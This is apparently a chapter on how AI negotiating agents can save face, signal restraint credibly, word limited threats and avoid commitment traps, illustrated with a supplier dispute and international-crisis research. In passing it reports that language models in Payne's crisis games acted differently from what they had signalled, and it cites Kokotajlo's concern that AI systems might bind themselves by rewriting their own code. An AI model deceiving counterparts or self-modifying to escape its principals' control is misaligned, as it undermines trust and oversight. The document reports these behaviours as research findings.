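All these experiments involved people, so applying their findings to AI counterparts takes some inference. An AI model may have no pride to wound, but its principal still has a reputation with customers, staff and investors, which is the source of the 20 in the supplier example. A manager who has to approve the agreement, or who reads the transcript afterwards, may reject terms that the supplier's agent was willing to accept.

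The manufacturer's agent should therefore help the people behind the supplier's model save face. Complimenting the model itself is probably useless. It is more useful to give the supplier's sales director a sentence to copy into a report to the board, and to keep gloating out of the transcript. Logging every message also makes private channels less private, since the log can leak or turn up in a lawsuit.

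A model may behave as if its standing were at risk. Payne suggested this as one reason the models in his crisis games never chose any of the most conciliatory actions. If a model learned this habit from human writing, wording that helps a person back down may also help the model, whether or not it can feel humiliated.

A counterpart can also pretend that it would lose face in order to get better terms. Its agent can easily write "My client cannot be seen to accept less than 60" even if that isn't true. The manufacturer's agent can respond by offering inexpensive ways to save face, such as confidentiality, a joint statement or a different structure for the same price. A supplier that is really worried about how it looks to its customers should value these offers. One that rejects them all and keeps asking for the extra 10 probably wants the money.

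### An offer the supplier can explain

The supplier in the earlier example would lose 20 by taking 50. The manufacturer's agent could give it the full 60, which would leave the manufacturer with 40. Alternatively, the agent could offer 50 and extend the contract from one year to three. The supplier would gain 3 from the added security, and the manufacturer would lose 2 from the reduced flexibility. The supplier could then tell its customers that it lowered its price in return for a long commitment, and that they could get a lower price too if they signed for three years. That would reduce its loss of face from 20 to, say, 5.

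The supplier gets 50 + 3 − 5 = 48, well above the 35 it expects from arbitration. The manufacturer gets 50 − 2 = 48, which is 8 more than if it had paid 60. Most of the improvement comes from the explanation, since the extension adds only 1 to the two sides' combined total.

If its principal has approved the longer term, the manufacturer's agent might write: "We propose 50 and a contract for three years instead of one. You are welcome to announce the new contract in your own words, and we will not comment on earlier figures." It should send this privately and without a new threat, so that the supplier doesn't appear to sign under pressure. The extension should also be real, because customers who read the contract would notice an empty concession. The terms may not stay secret for decades, as Kennedy's concession did, and the supplier's customers could soon ask for the same ones.

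### Does an easy exit reward aggression?

If the manufacturer always offers a dignified way to back down, the supplier has less to fear from announcing an outrageous demand. Suppose the supplier could have had 50 without any announcement. If it announces 60, it gets 60 if the manufacturer gives in and 48 if the supplier backs down. If *r* is the chance that the manufacturer gives in, the announcement is worth 60*r* + 48(1 − *r*) on average, which is more than 50 whenever *r* is above one sixth. If the supplier had no way to back down and failed bluffs ended in arbitration, the announcement would be worth more than 50 only when *r* was above 60%.

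So the objection has some force, but the exit itself affects *r*. Without the longer contract, the supplier would accept only deals that cost the manufacturer more than 55. Even if it pays 60, the manufacturer keeps 40, which is better than the 35 it expects from arbitration, so it has good reason to give in. With the longer contract available, it can keep 48 by holding firm. A manufacturer with an exit to offer is therefore less likely to pay the 60, and a supplier that knows this gains little by demanding it.

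Backing down should still leave the supplier worse off than if it had never made the demand, as it does here, by 2. An agent that improved the extension until it was worth 10 to the supplier would be rewarding it for announcing the demand, even if neither side described it that way.

The Cuban missile crisis leaves open whether such an exit rewards the side that escalated. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in secret and gained an American pledge not to invade the island and a promise to remove missiles from Turkey, so in a narrow sense he was rewarded. He also had to publicly withdraw the missiles and bombers he had sent, and the two governments later set up a direct line and agreed a nuclear test ban. Someone who thinks Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba will see the terms as reassurance that conceded little, while someone who thinks he was testing Kennedy's nerve will worry that they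 conceded too much.

An aggressor can also offer its opponent a face-saving way to back down. In Quek's American experiment, the invader's reassuring words made it easier for a president to break a promise, and the invader took the neighbouring country. If a supplier stops a manufacturer's shipments and then suggests how the manufacturer could explain to its shareholders why it paid 60, the manufacturer's agent should first decide whether the deal is worth 60.

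## What makes a signal of restraint believable?

Suppose the dispute over the late shipment has ended, and the supplier's agent writes that its principal will never again hold goods back to get a better price. The manufacturer's agent learns almost nothing from this message, because a sincere supplier would send the same one as a supplier that planned to hold goods back again once the manufacturer had stopped keeping spare parts.

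Some plain statements are believable because the speaker gives something up by making them. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes a model in which two states bargain over two issues at once. A state that admits it cares less about one issue gives up its chance of winning on that issue, so the other state has reason to believe what it says about the issue it values more. Similarly, a supplier's agent that says "price matters most to us, and we can be flexible on dates" invites the manufacturer to ask for better dates. But an agent gives up nothing when it promises future restraint, so the manufacturer needs some other reason to believe the promise.

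### A gesture that only a sincere party would make

A costly signal can give the other party a reason to believe it, because an insincere party would not find it worth the cost. Suppose a supplier wants to restore a manufacturer's trust. A sincere supplier expects to gain 12 from this, mostly through larger orders. An opportunist wants the trust only to cheat once, which would gain it 5 before the manufacturer stopped dealing with it.

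If a gesture of goodwill costs 8, the sincere supplier still comes out 4 ahead but the opportunist ends up 3 behind, so only the sincere supplier makes it. If the gesture costs 3, the sincere supplier gains 9 and the opportunist gains 2, so both make it and the manufacturer can't tell which type it is dealing with. The manufacturer can tell them apart if the gesture costs between 5 and 12. Above 12, even the sincere supplier would lose by making it.

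The manufacturer's agent has to estimate these numbers, and it can get them wrong. If another customer would pay a high price for the withheld goods, cheating might be worth 9, and an opportunist would spend 8 to set it up. An agent should therefore estimate what its counterpart could gain by cheating before it trusts a costly gesture. It should also be careful about inferring dishonesty from the lack of a gesture, since an honest supplier may be short of cash.

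In this example, the sincere supplier spends 8 to prove something that was already true. It can often avoid that waste because, as Yoder points out, a signal only has to be costly for a dishonest sender. Suppose the supplier deposits 8 with a third party and gets it back after delivering on time. A sincere supplier loses almost nothing, but an opportunist that cheats gains 5 and loses the 8 it deposited. An opportunist might also pay the deposit and then deliver on time to get it back, which is just as good for the manufacturer while the deposit lasts.

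### Four ways to pay for a signal

In a 1997 paper on how states signal their interests, Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it pays for something at the outset that does not affect whether it would later be better off fighting or giving way. It ties its hands when it does something that will leave it worse off if it breaks its word, but it loses nothing if it keeps its word or nobody challenges it.

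Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds of cost, including two that Fearon had not discussed.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | Example of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
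| Sunk | At once | No | The supplier pays for air freight to replace the late parts |
| Instalment | Later | No | The supplier commits to a year's rent on a warehouse beside the manufacturer's plant |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, it gets the money back | The supplier pays a deposit that it recovers by delivering on time |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | The supplier accepts a contract penalty for withholding goods |

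In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly (2025) points out that South Korea and the United States would lose money or political support by cancelling or moving a joint military exercise, and that leaders can tie their hands by making promises in public. Real gestures often combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend a country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost.

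Instalments are a weak signal when the sender can easily stop paying them. A warehouse lease, for example, is a poor signal if the supplier can cancel it next month without a penalty.

Quek tested all four kinds in 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. The threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

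| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four types of cost, a small cost was no more convincing than no cost at all, perhaps because, as Fearon had suggested, a sender who could have paid more and chose not to looks half-hearted. Only reducible costs made the signal more convincing at both the low and high levels, possibly because people find it natural that the sender would want its money back. The high instalment cost was not clearly better than none, so people seem to discount costs that a sender has yet to pay.

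These results are safer to compare across a row than down a column. The scores for costless threats alone range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the questions must have influenced the answers. Quek tested threats of war rather than promises of restraint. The logic of a deposit is the same for both, but no participant judged whether a country would hold back.

### Signals that nobody receives

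A sender can choose the right signal and still fail to convince. In an earlier set of games, which Quek published in 2016, players who had been randomly given a stronger reason to fight were more likely to send a costly signal, as the theory predicts. But opponents were equally likely to give way whether or not they had seen the signal, and about half gave way to a threat that had cost nothing. The signal cost 2 on the ten-point scale, which should have been enough under the game's rules to separate serious players from bluffers.

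Other researchers have found in surveys that sunk costs and tied hands do make threats more believable. Perhaps a survey question prompts people to think about what a cost means, whereas players in a game have to work it out themselves. A negotiating agent also has to work it out itself, while reading a long conversation and attending to many other things.

An agent that makes a costly gesture should explain it. If a supplier pays for air freight without saying why, the manufacturer's agent may record it as an ordinary delivery. The supplier's agent could instead write, "We paid for air freight ourselves because we want you to be able to rely on our dates." This message is free to send and proves nothing by itself, but it directs the manufacturer to an invoice it can check.

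### Showing resolve and showing goodwill

Agents in a dispute often need to signal both resolve and benign intent. They signal resolve to convince the other side that they will fight, or accept a breakdown, rather than give way, and they signal benign intent to convince it that their aims are limited and that cooperation is safe. Either signal can weaken the other.

When Kennedy announced the quarantine of Cuba on 22 October 1962, he also said that the families of American personnel had left the US base at Guantanamo. Quek treats this as a reducible cost, because moving them early made a war less harmful to the United States. Shortly before Khrushchev wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement, he received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. These preparations were convincing because countries make them before a war, and for the same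 reason they could not reassure anyone that the United States did not want one.

The supplier has the same difficulty. It could make its threat to withhold parts more credible by finding another buyer for them, but the manufacturer might then expect to be abandoned and start replacing the supplier. It could instead reassure the manufacturer by delivering three months' parts in advance, but then it would have nothing left to withhold.

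The political scientist Andrew Kydd models reassurance as a game in which neither side knows what the other wants. A trustworthy side would rather cooperate than exploit its counterpart, but it will still hold back if it is too afraid of being exploited. Suppose the manufacturer would gain 6 by relying on a sincere supplier and lose 9 by relying on an opportunist. If *t* is the chance that the supplier is sincere, relying on it is worthwhile only when 6*t* is more than 9(1 − *t*), so *t* must be above 60%. A manufacturer that puts the chance at 50% will refuse, even if both firms are sincere and want the deal.

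A signal can change this without removing all doubt. If every sincere supplier would make a certain gesture and a third of opportunists would too, seeing it raises the manufacturer's estimate that the supplier is sincere from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/3), or 75%, which is enough. Kydd suggests beginning where the stakes are lower. In an example Yoder quotes, two states sign a trade treaty first, and the trust they gain allows them to cooperate on security.

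Yoder argues that showing restraint believably is harder than Kydd's model implies, and harder than showing resolve. One obstacle is that a side whose power is growing has good reason to behave well until it is strong. American observers could learn little about China's aims from its cooperation in the early 2000s, because a hostile China would also have avoided a confrontation while it was growing. A supplier can learn just as little from the good behaviour of a manufacturer that is about to bring in a second supplier.

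Another obstacle is that sending an honest signal of goodwill often harms the sender. A leader who publicly vows to fight loses nothing if the vow is sincere, but a peaceful state that reduces its army becomes more vulnerable to everyone. Public promises of restraint are also weaker than public threats, because voters seldom punish a leader for abandoning a concession to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which leaders faced a smaller political penalty for breaking such a promise than for failing to carry out a threat, or no penalty at all.

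The last obstacle is ambiguity about motives. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect national identity, which matters little to the United States, or an ambition to control shipping routes, which matters a great deal. A state that wanted to control shipping routes would claim to be motivated by national identity. By contrast, when two sides openly disagree about one thing, each gains by saying what it values most.

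Yoder doesn't conclude that reassurance is impossible, and firms should find it easier than states do. Courts can enforce penalty clauses, so a supplier can commit itself at little cost without relying on the public to punish it for breaking its word. Ambiguous motives are still a problem for firms, so if a supplier stops a shipment, its agent should say whether the reason is the price, an unpaid bill or a shortage, and provide whatever evidence it has.

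### Osgood's small steps

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), a way to start reassuring an enemy without first reaching an agreement. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports his argument that the great powers already habitually responded to each other's moves, and that this habit had produced an arms race but could also reduce tension.

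One side announces that it intends to reduce tension, then announces and carries out a small conciliatory step. It invites the other side to respond but doesn't make the step conditional on a response. It keeps its ability to retaliate, answers exploitation in proportion, and takes larger steps only if the other side reciprocates. The Belfer Center explains that each step was meant to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. It also says Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he began his own initiative towards the Soviet Union in 1963, the year of the nuclear test ban.

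Several small steps can add up to a believable signal, even though a single gesture costing 3 gave the manufacturer no information in the earlier example. If the supplier takes four steps costing 2 each before the manufacturer exposes itself to any cheating, an opportunist would have to spend 8 to gain 5. The manufacturer can welcome each step and return it in kind, but it should keep its spare parts until the supplier's steps have cost more in total than cheating would gain.

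The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) reports finding "virtually no empirical evidence" that rivals reciprocate when the United States holds back on nuclear weapons and missile defence. This is a serious objection to restraint as a general policy, but a weaker one to GRIT, which also requires the other side to hear about the step, understand it as an invitation to reciprocate and expect a response if it takes advantage.

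### Lindskold's experiments

Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) describes a typical version, in which the programmed opponent stated its intentions in general terms, announced its choices in advance and retaliated to some extent when the participant exploited it.

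Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) ran the most useful test of whether the announcements matter, in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*. They classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors and had them play 30 rounds against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time for the first ten rounds, then used one of three strategies for the next ten: GRIT, tit-for-tat or cooperating every time. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Cooperating every time without explanation did not work, even though it was the most generous strategy.

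GPT-5.2 did not explain why it held back in Payne's open-ended crisis games, so its opponents could read its restraint as weakness. This may help explain why they took advantage of it. A model that announced each act of restraint and responded proportionately to exploitation might have done better, though Payne did not test one.

GRIT also worked when it was risky for the side that began it. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) had 96 people choose before, after or at the same time as a simulated player. Those who chose second could see it cooperate and then exploit it safely in that round. In all three arrangements, people cooperated more with GRIT than with an opponent that continued to cooperate half the time. The difference lasted through ten further rounds in which the simulated player cooperated unconditionally. This comparison is less informative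 than the one from 1983, because the control player may have been less cooperative as well as less communicative.

Conciliation can also work after open hostility. *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates* (Lindskold, Betz and Walters, 1986) reports two studies with 200 people in which a simulated player began by competing with, threatening or insulting the participant, then switched to carefully explained conciliation. Participants became more cooperative however the player had begun. When the player in the second study went back to competing without explanation, participants became highly competitive again.

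How hard a player has retaliated beforehand also seems to matter. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women could impose a ten-point penalty on a simulated opponent. The opponent took back 0, 5, 10 or 20 points, then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, women who had lost ten points, matching the penalty, cooperated more than those who had lost five or 20. The opponent may have looked easy to exploit after taking five points and hostile after taking 20.

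All of this evidence comes from short games against a programmed opponent. Participants saw at once whether the opponent had cooperated, whereas a manufacturer may never learn why a truck was late. Participants also had little to lose and no board to answer to. The experiments support announcing a conciliatory step and explaining it, but they can't show how often a rival government or a company under financial pressure would respond.

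### When a stronger threat makes a weaker promise

The supplier may still need to threaten something. Schelling pointed out that a threat needs an assurance, but the things that make a threat credible can make the assurance less credible. Pauly first described this problem in a 2024 article, and in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) he calls it the assurance dilemma.

Suppose the supplier's agent demands 5 from the manufacturer and threatens to withhold a shipment, which would cost the manufacturer 20. Let *t* be the chance that the manufacturer suffers this harm if it refuses, and *u* the chance that it suffers the harm even if it complies. Refusing costs 20*t* on average, and complying costs 5 + 20*u*. The manufacturer should comply only if 20(*t* − *u*) is more than 5, which means *t* must exceed *u* by more than a quarter.

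If *t* is 60% and *u* is 20%, the gap is 40 points and the threat works. The supplier could then make the threat more frightening by cancelling the truck, promising the goods to another buyer and raising two old grievances. If that raised *t* to 90% and *u* to 70%, the gap would shrink to 20 points, and the manufacturer would do better to refuse even though the threat had become more credible.

Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment after complying. The coercer may be insincere, or may have attached several demands to the same punishment, so that meeting only one of them does not prevent it. Someone else on the coercer's side may insist on punishing. The concession may also reveal something that leads to new demands.

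The threat of continued sanctions failed this way against Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons programmes and admitted inspectors, but it would not disclose everything about its past work. Its leaders came to believe that nothing they did would end the sanctions, which left them little reason to comply. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

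Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after long talks with the United States and Britain. Pauly credits the two governments' efforts to keep opponents of a deal out of the talks, and their decision to show Libya what they already knew, so that a confession would not give them new grounds for punishment. In 2011, American and British air power helped to topple Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi. North Korea now cites Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. The American and British assurance was believable enough to get an agreement, but breaking it made later assurances harder to believe.

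Credible threats sometimes win concessions without reassurance. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, though Pauly stresses that the concession was partial and that Iran then sought assurances. American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how researchers count. Those rates fit Pauly's argument, but they could also be low because the United States tends to make difficult demands.

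### Power and a record of stopping

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested part of this directly in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. In 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed for more.

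Giving China the stronger forces raised the credibility of its threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of its assurance by about 0.2. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised the credibility of the assurance by about 0.3, didn't change the credibility of the threat, and made people about 13% less willing to resist. In the terms used above, power raised both *t* and *u*, while a record of restraint lowered only *u*.

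More power still helped China overall in this scenario, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues warn that this could reverse when a threat is already highly credible. A large retailer whose agent bargains with small suppliers may be in that position. The suppliers already believe it can hurt them, so a reputation for restraint would probably help the retailer more than another show of strength. The evidence comes from one survey of the public about one imaginary crisis, and company negotiators may judge differently.

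### How to word a threat

If an agent must threaten, it should keep *u* low by stating exactly which act will prevent the harm, making only one demand, and saying when the harm will end. It should also threaten something limited. Suppose the supplier threatens to delay only half the shipment, which would cost the manufacturer 10. If *t* is 90% and *u* is 10%, refusing costs the manufacturer 9 on average, and complying costs 5 + 1 = 6. The smaller threat therefore succeeds, although the larger one failed with a *u* of 70%.

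A supplier's agent with an unpaid invoice might write: "If the May invoice is still unpaid at noon on Friday, we will hold half of Monday's shipment. We will send it within one day of receiving payment. Our other deliveries will continue. The talks about next year's price are separate, and paying this invoice will not change our offer of an even split."

The manufacturer can see what it has to do and what will happen when it does. Keeping the price talks separate is what Pauly calls disentangling demands. The agent should also check beforehand that its principal's warehouse will release the goods within a day, because the promise would be false if a manager held them longer. It should avoid adding "whatever happens" or "this is final", because an agent can leave itself too little room to change course.

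### What an AI agent can offer as proof

Friendly text is a weak signal of restraint, especially from a language model. A person who writes a long, thoughtful letter has at least spent an afternoon on it, but a model can write a thousand for a few dollars, and an opportunist's model can write them equally well. Computing time has the same problem. If an extra hour of analysis costs much less than the 5 an opportunist could gain by cheating, both kinds of supplier will pay for it. Spending more than 5 on computing would separate them in principle, but the counterpart would struggle to verify the spending, and the money would be lost.

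Money in escrow, held by a third party that releases it on agreed terms, serves the same purpose, and an honest sender gets it back. The deposit has to be large enough that the sender's average loss from cheating exceeds the gain, given the chance of getting away with it. If the manufacturer can prove only half of all deliberate delays, a supplier that cheats loses the deposit half the time. A deposit of 8 then costs it 4 on average, which is too little to deter a gain of 5, so the deposit would have to be more than 10. Better evidence, such as the carrier's tracking data, reduces the deposit needed.

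The two agents can also carry out the deal in stages. Suppose the 5 from cheating comes from withholding a whole quarter's parts. If the supplier delivers them in ten equal batches and the manufacturer pays for each as it arrives, withholding one batch gains the supplier only about 0.5 before the manufacturer stops buying. An opportunist would make a gesture costing 3 to gain 5, but not to gain 0.5, so the gesture is now believable. Software can easily manage ten small exchanges, which people would find tedious. The risk of cheating is highest at the last batch because no later business depends on it, so any deposit should stay in place until that batch arrives.

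A firm can let the counterpart, or an auditor whom both trust, inspect the rules that limit its agent. An instruction such as "never withhold goods unfairly" is weak evidence, because a model may not follow it. Payne's models often acted differently from what they had signalled. The firm can offer stronger evidence by showing a check in the ordering software that blocks the agent from stopping a shipment unless an invoice is at least ten days overdue. The inspector also needs proof that the inspected software is the version in use. However, a customer that knows the rule can pay every invoice nine days late. The firm should reveal the limits on harm but keep its lowest acceptable price private.

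Logs can provide evidence of the agent's past behavior, the kind of evidence that changed opinions in the survey by Cebul and colleagues. The most relevant figure is how often the agent carried out a threatened harm, or added a new demand, after the counterpart had complied, which is a direct estimate of *u*. If the agent kept its side in 39 of the 40 cases where a counterpart complied, the next counterpart has better evidence than a promise. The log must cover every dispute, because a firm could otherwise show only the good ones, and an outside party should hold it so that nobody can edit it. It should also record which model and instructions were in use, because an earlier agent's record is weaker evidence of how its replacement will behave.

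A newly deployed agent has no record of kept promises. It could begin with a full deposit and ask the counterpart to accept a smaller one as that record grows.

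## How does a negotiator avoid being trapped by its own commitments?

A deposit makes a promise of restraint believable by making it expensive to break. The same device can hold an agent to a demand. The supplier could sign a contract to pay a third party 30 if it accepts less than 60. The manufacturer then has good reason to believe that the supplier won't take 50. But if the manufacturer still refuses to pay 60, the supplier has to go to arbitration and take 35. This is a commitment trap, in which an agent's own earlier commitment forces it into a result it does not want.

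### Winning by giving up a choice

Negotiators accept this risk because binding oneself can work very well. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000, which the seller knows. If the buyer says he will never pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he owes $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

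The bet works only if the seller knows about it and nobody can easily cancel it. If the seller can reach the third party, she can offer them a small sum to call off the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if they refuse, which would leave them with nothing.

Schelling describes other ways to bind oneself. Union leaders can stir up their members so much that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than they had demanded. A principal can also send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. An AI agent suits this tactic well because, at almost no cost, a firm can set a limit of 60 in the software, leave no manager on call and tell the counterpart it has done both.

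A negotiator can be trapped if both sides commit themselves. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter and bind themselves when they sign. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one.

### When both agents bind themselves

Suppose that before talks begin, each agent in the dispute over 100 can bind itself to accept no less than 60. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The supplier's result is listed first.

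| | Manufacturer binds itself | Manufacturer stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier binds itself | 35 and 35 | 60 and 40 |
| Supplier stays flexible | 40 and 60 | 50 and 50 |

Each agent does better by doing the opposite of the other. The supplier gains 10 by binding itself if the manufacturer stays flexible, but loses 5 by doing so if the manufacturer also binds itself. The game therefore has two stable results, each with one side binding itself and the other giving way, but two similar agents have no way of knowing which of them should give way.

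In the symmetric equilibrium, both agents bind themselves with the same probability *p*, set so that neither would gain by changing its behaviour. An agent's expected payoff is 35*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 − 25*p*, if it binds itself, and 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 − 10*p*, if it stays flexible. These are equal when *p* is 2/3. Both agents then bind themselves in 4/9 of disputes, so talks fail about 44% of the time, and each side's expected payoff is about 43.3.

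Both agents would get 50 if neither could bind itself. But if only one gave up that ability, it would get 40, because its counterpart would then always demand 60.

People do better than this calculation suggests. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other set the least she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In theory, a responder who can commit in advance should take 10 euros, but responders committed to demanding roughly half. When both players could commit at the same time, both chose about half. In late rounds, these pairs lost almost nothing to disagreement, while pairs who could not commit still lost a significant amount.

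Commitments can even prevent conflict when both sides have the same idea of a fair result. Half is the obvious fair split of 12 euros, but a supply contract has no obvious fair price. Two agents that are each instructed to get at least 60 have no shared idea of a fair result.

### What backing down costs

A negotiator can also bind itself by making a demand in public. Political scientists use the term audience costs for the damage a leader suffers at home after making a public threat and then backing down. In 1994, Fearon made the idea central to the study of crises.

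A public demand binds a negotiator only if these costs are large enough. The supplier that publicly demanded 60 preferred arbitration to an offer of 50 because backing down would have cost it 20. If backing down would cost only 10, the offer is worth 40 and the supplier should take it. A manufacturer that knows this can safely refuse to pay 60. The demand binds the supplier only if backing down costs more than 15.

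Researchers disagree about how large audience costs are. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in 2011 that real leaders usually keep their threats vague, and that the public cares more about whether the policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen historical crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had affected the outcomes.

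The historical record is hard to interpret because leaders who fear the penalty for backing down avoid making threats they might have to abandon. Surveys avoid that problem, but their respondents are judging an imaginary president. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed that some people penalise the leader for threatening force rather than for backing down. Audience costs are probably real, but they vary too much for an agent to rely on a public demand to bind it, or to assume it can drop one without penalty.

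The opponent can also reduce the penalty for backing down. The counterthreats, reassurances and appeals to norms that Quek tested in *Untying Hands* made Americans more forgiving of a president who backed down and reduced the damage they thought his retreat had done to the country's reputation. Quek claims only that an opponent can reduce these penalties, and a single survey cannot show whether a reputation recovers over the following months. But a reduction may be enough, because an offer of 50 becomes acceptable once the manufacturer brings the supplier's penalty of 20 below 15.

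### Handing the threat to a machine

A leader who has made a public threat can still back down and accept the consequences, unless a machine carries out the threat automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automating a threat makes it more believable.

In three studies, people in Britain imagined that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically when it detects an attack. Only the first study stated outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The members of parliament read both versions, while each member of the public read only one.

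| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia carries it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

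The public found the automated threat more credible in both studies. The politicians did not, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates of a machine's credibility, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. All participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's orders, but a real government would have to convince its opponent that the system was switched on, and the study did not test how.

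Automated threats are dangerous because they can fail too. In the first study, between 42% and 47% of people still supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version. If NATO crossed it, a human leader could decide at the last moment not to start a nuclear war, but an automated system would launch.

An automatic retaliation system might also launch by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. A fully automatic system would have no one to make that judgment. Commercial software can fail in the same way. If a supplier's system cancels all deliveries whenever an invoice is ten days overdue, customers will take the threat seriously, but the system will also cancel deliveries when a bank has delayed the payment by mistake.

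### The race to commit first

If the first agent to bind itself gets 60 and the other gets 40, each has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could therefore make commitments before thinking them through.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Once such an agent learns that its counterpart is committed to 60, it gives in, because 40 is better than 35. Its counterpart can foresee this and gains by committing early. Both would benefit from learning more before committing, but each risks being the one that gives in if it waits. The race depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time. An agent loses when it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so it may even prefer not to find out what the other is doing.

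In his example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying by different rules of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

These rules can conflict even in the supplier's dispute. Suppose a regulation prevents the supplier from receiving more than 55. The Nash solution still gives it 50, a gain of 15 for each side. But the supplier could now gain at most 20, while the manufacturer could gain 30. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side 60% of its maximum gain, which is 12 for the supplier and 18 for the manufacturer, so the supplier ends up with 47. If the supplier is bound to reject anything below 50 and the manufacturer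 is bound to pay no more than 47, the gap of 3 prevents a deal and each ends up with 35.

One objection is that sensible agents would anticipate this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the race leads them to commit before they are sensible enough. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or carry them out. He answers that software can bind itself more completely than a person can, by changing its own code, and that very powerful systems may care less about their reputations. He isn't certain the problem is a big one. It should be milder for commercial agents, since firms depend on repeat business and the worst result in this dispute is 35. But a firm that hears its competitors are deploying agents with fixed limits may well rush to do the same.

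A conditional commitment removes much of the reason to hurry. The supplier's agent could commit to staying flexible if the manufacturer does, and to demanding 60 if the manufacturer binds itself. The manufacturer would then get 35 by binding itself and 50 by staying flexible. If both agents made this commitment, they would never clash. However, the manufacturer has to believe that the supplier would carry out the threat, even though doing so would leave the supplier with 35 instead of 40. Each agent also has to be able to see whether the other is bound.

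Programs that can read each other could solve both problems. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. In this dispute, each side could submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, stay flexible. Otherwise, demand 60." If both do, each gets 50. A side that switches to always demanding 60 gets 35, and one that switches to always staying flexible gets 40, so neither side gains by switching.

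This version is fragile because two programs that differ by one comma would go to arbitration. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will too, even if its code is different. Nobody can prove from a language model's billions of parameters that it will cooperate. But two firms could each let the other inspect a short program that controls when its model may make binding commitments.

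The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested refusing unfair demands only some of the time. If the manufacturer insists on 60, the supplier accepts its 40 60% of the time. The manufacturer expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35 = 50, so it gains nothing by insisting. If the manufacturer insists on only 53, the supplier can accept 83% of the time, so small disagreements about fairness seldom end in arbitration. However, a board may not like an agent that settles contracts by chance.

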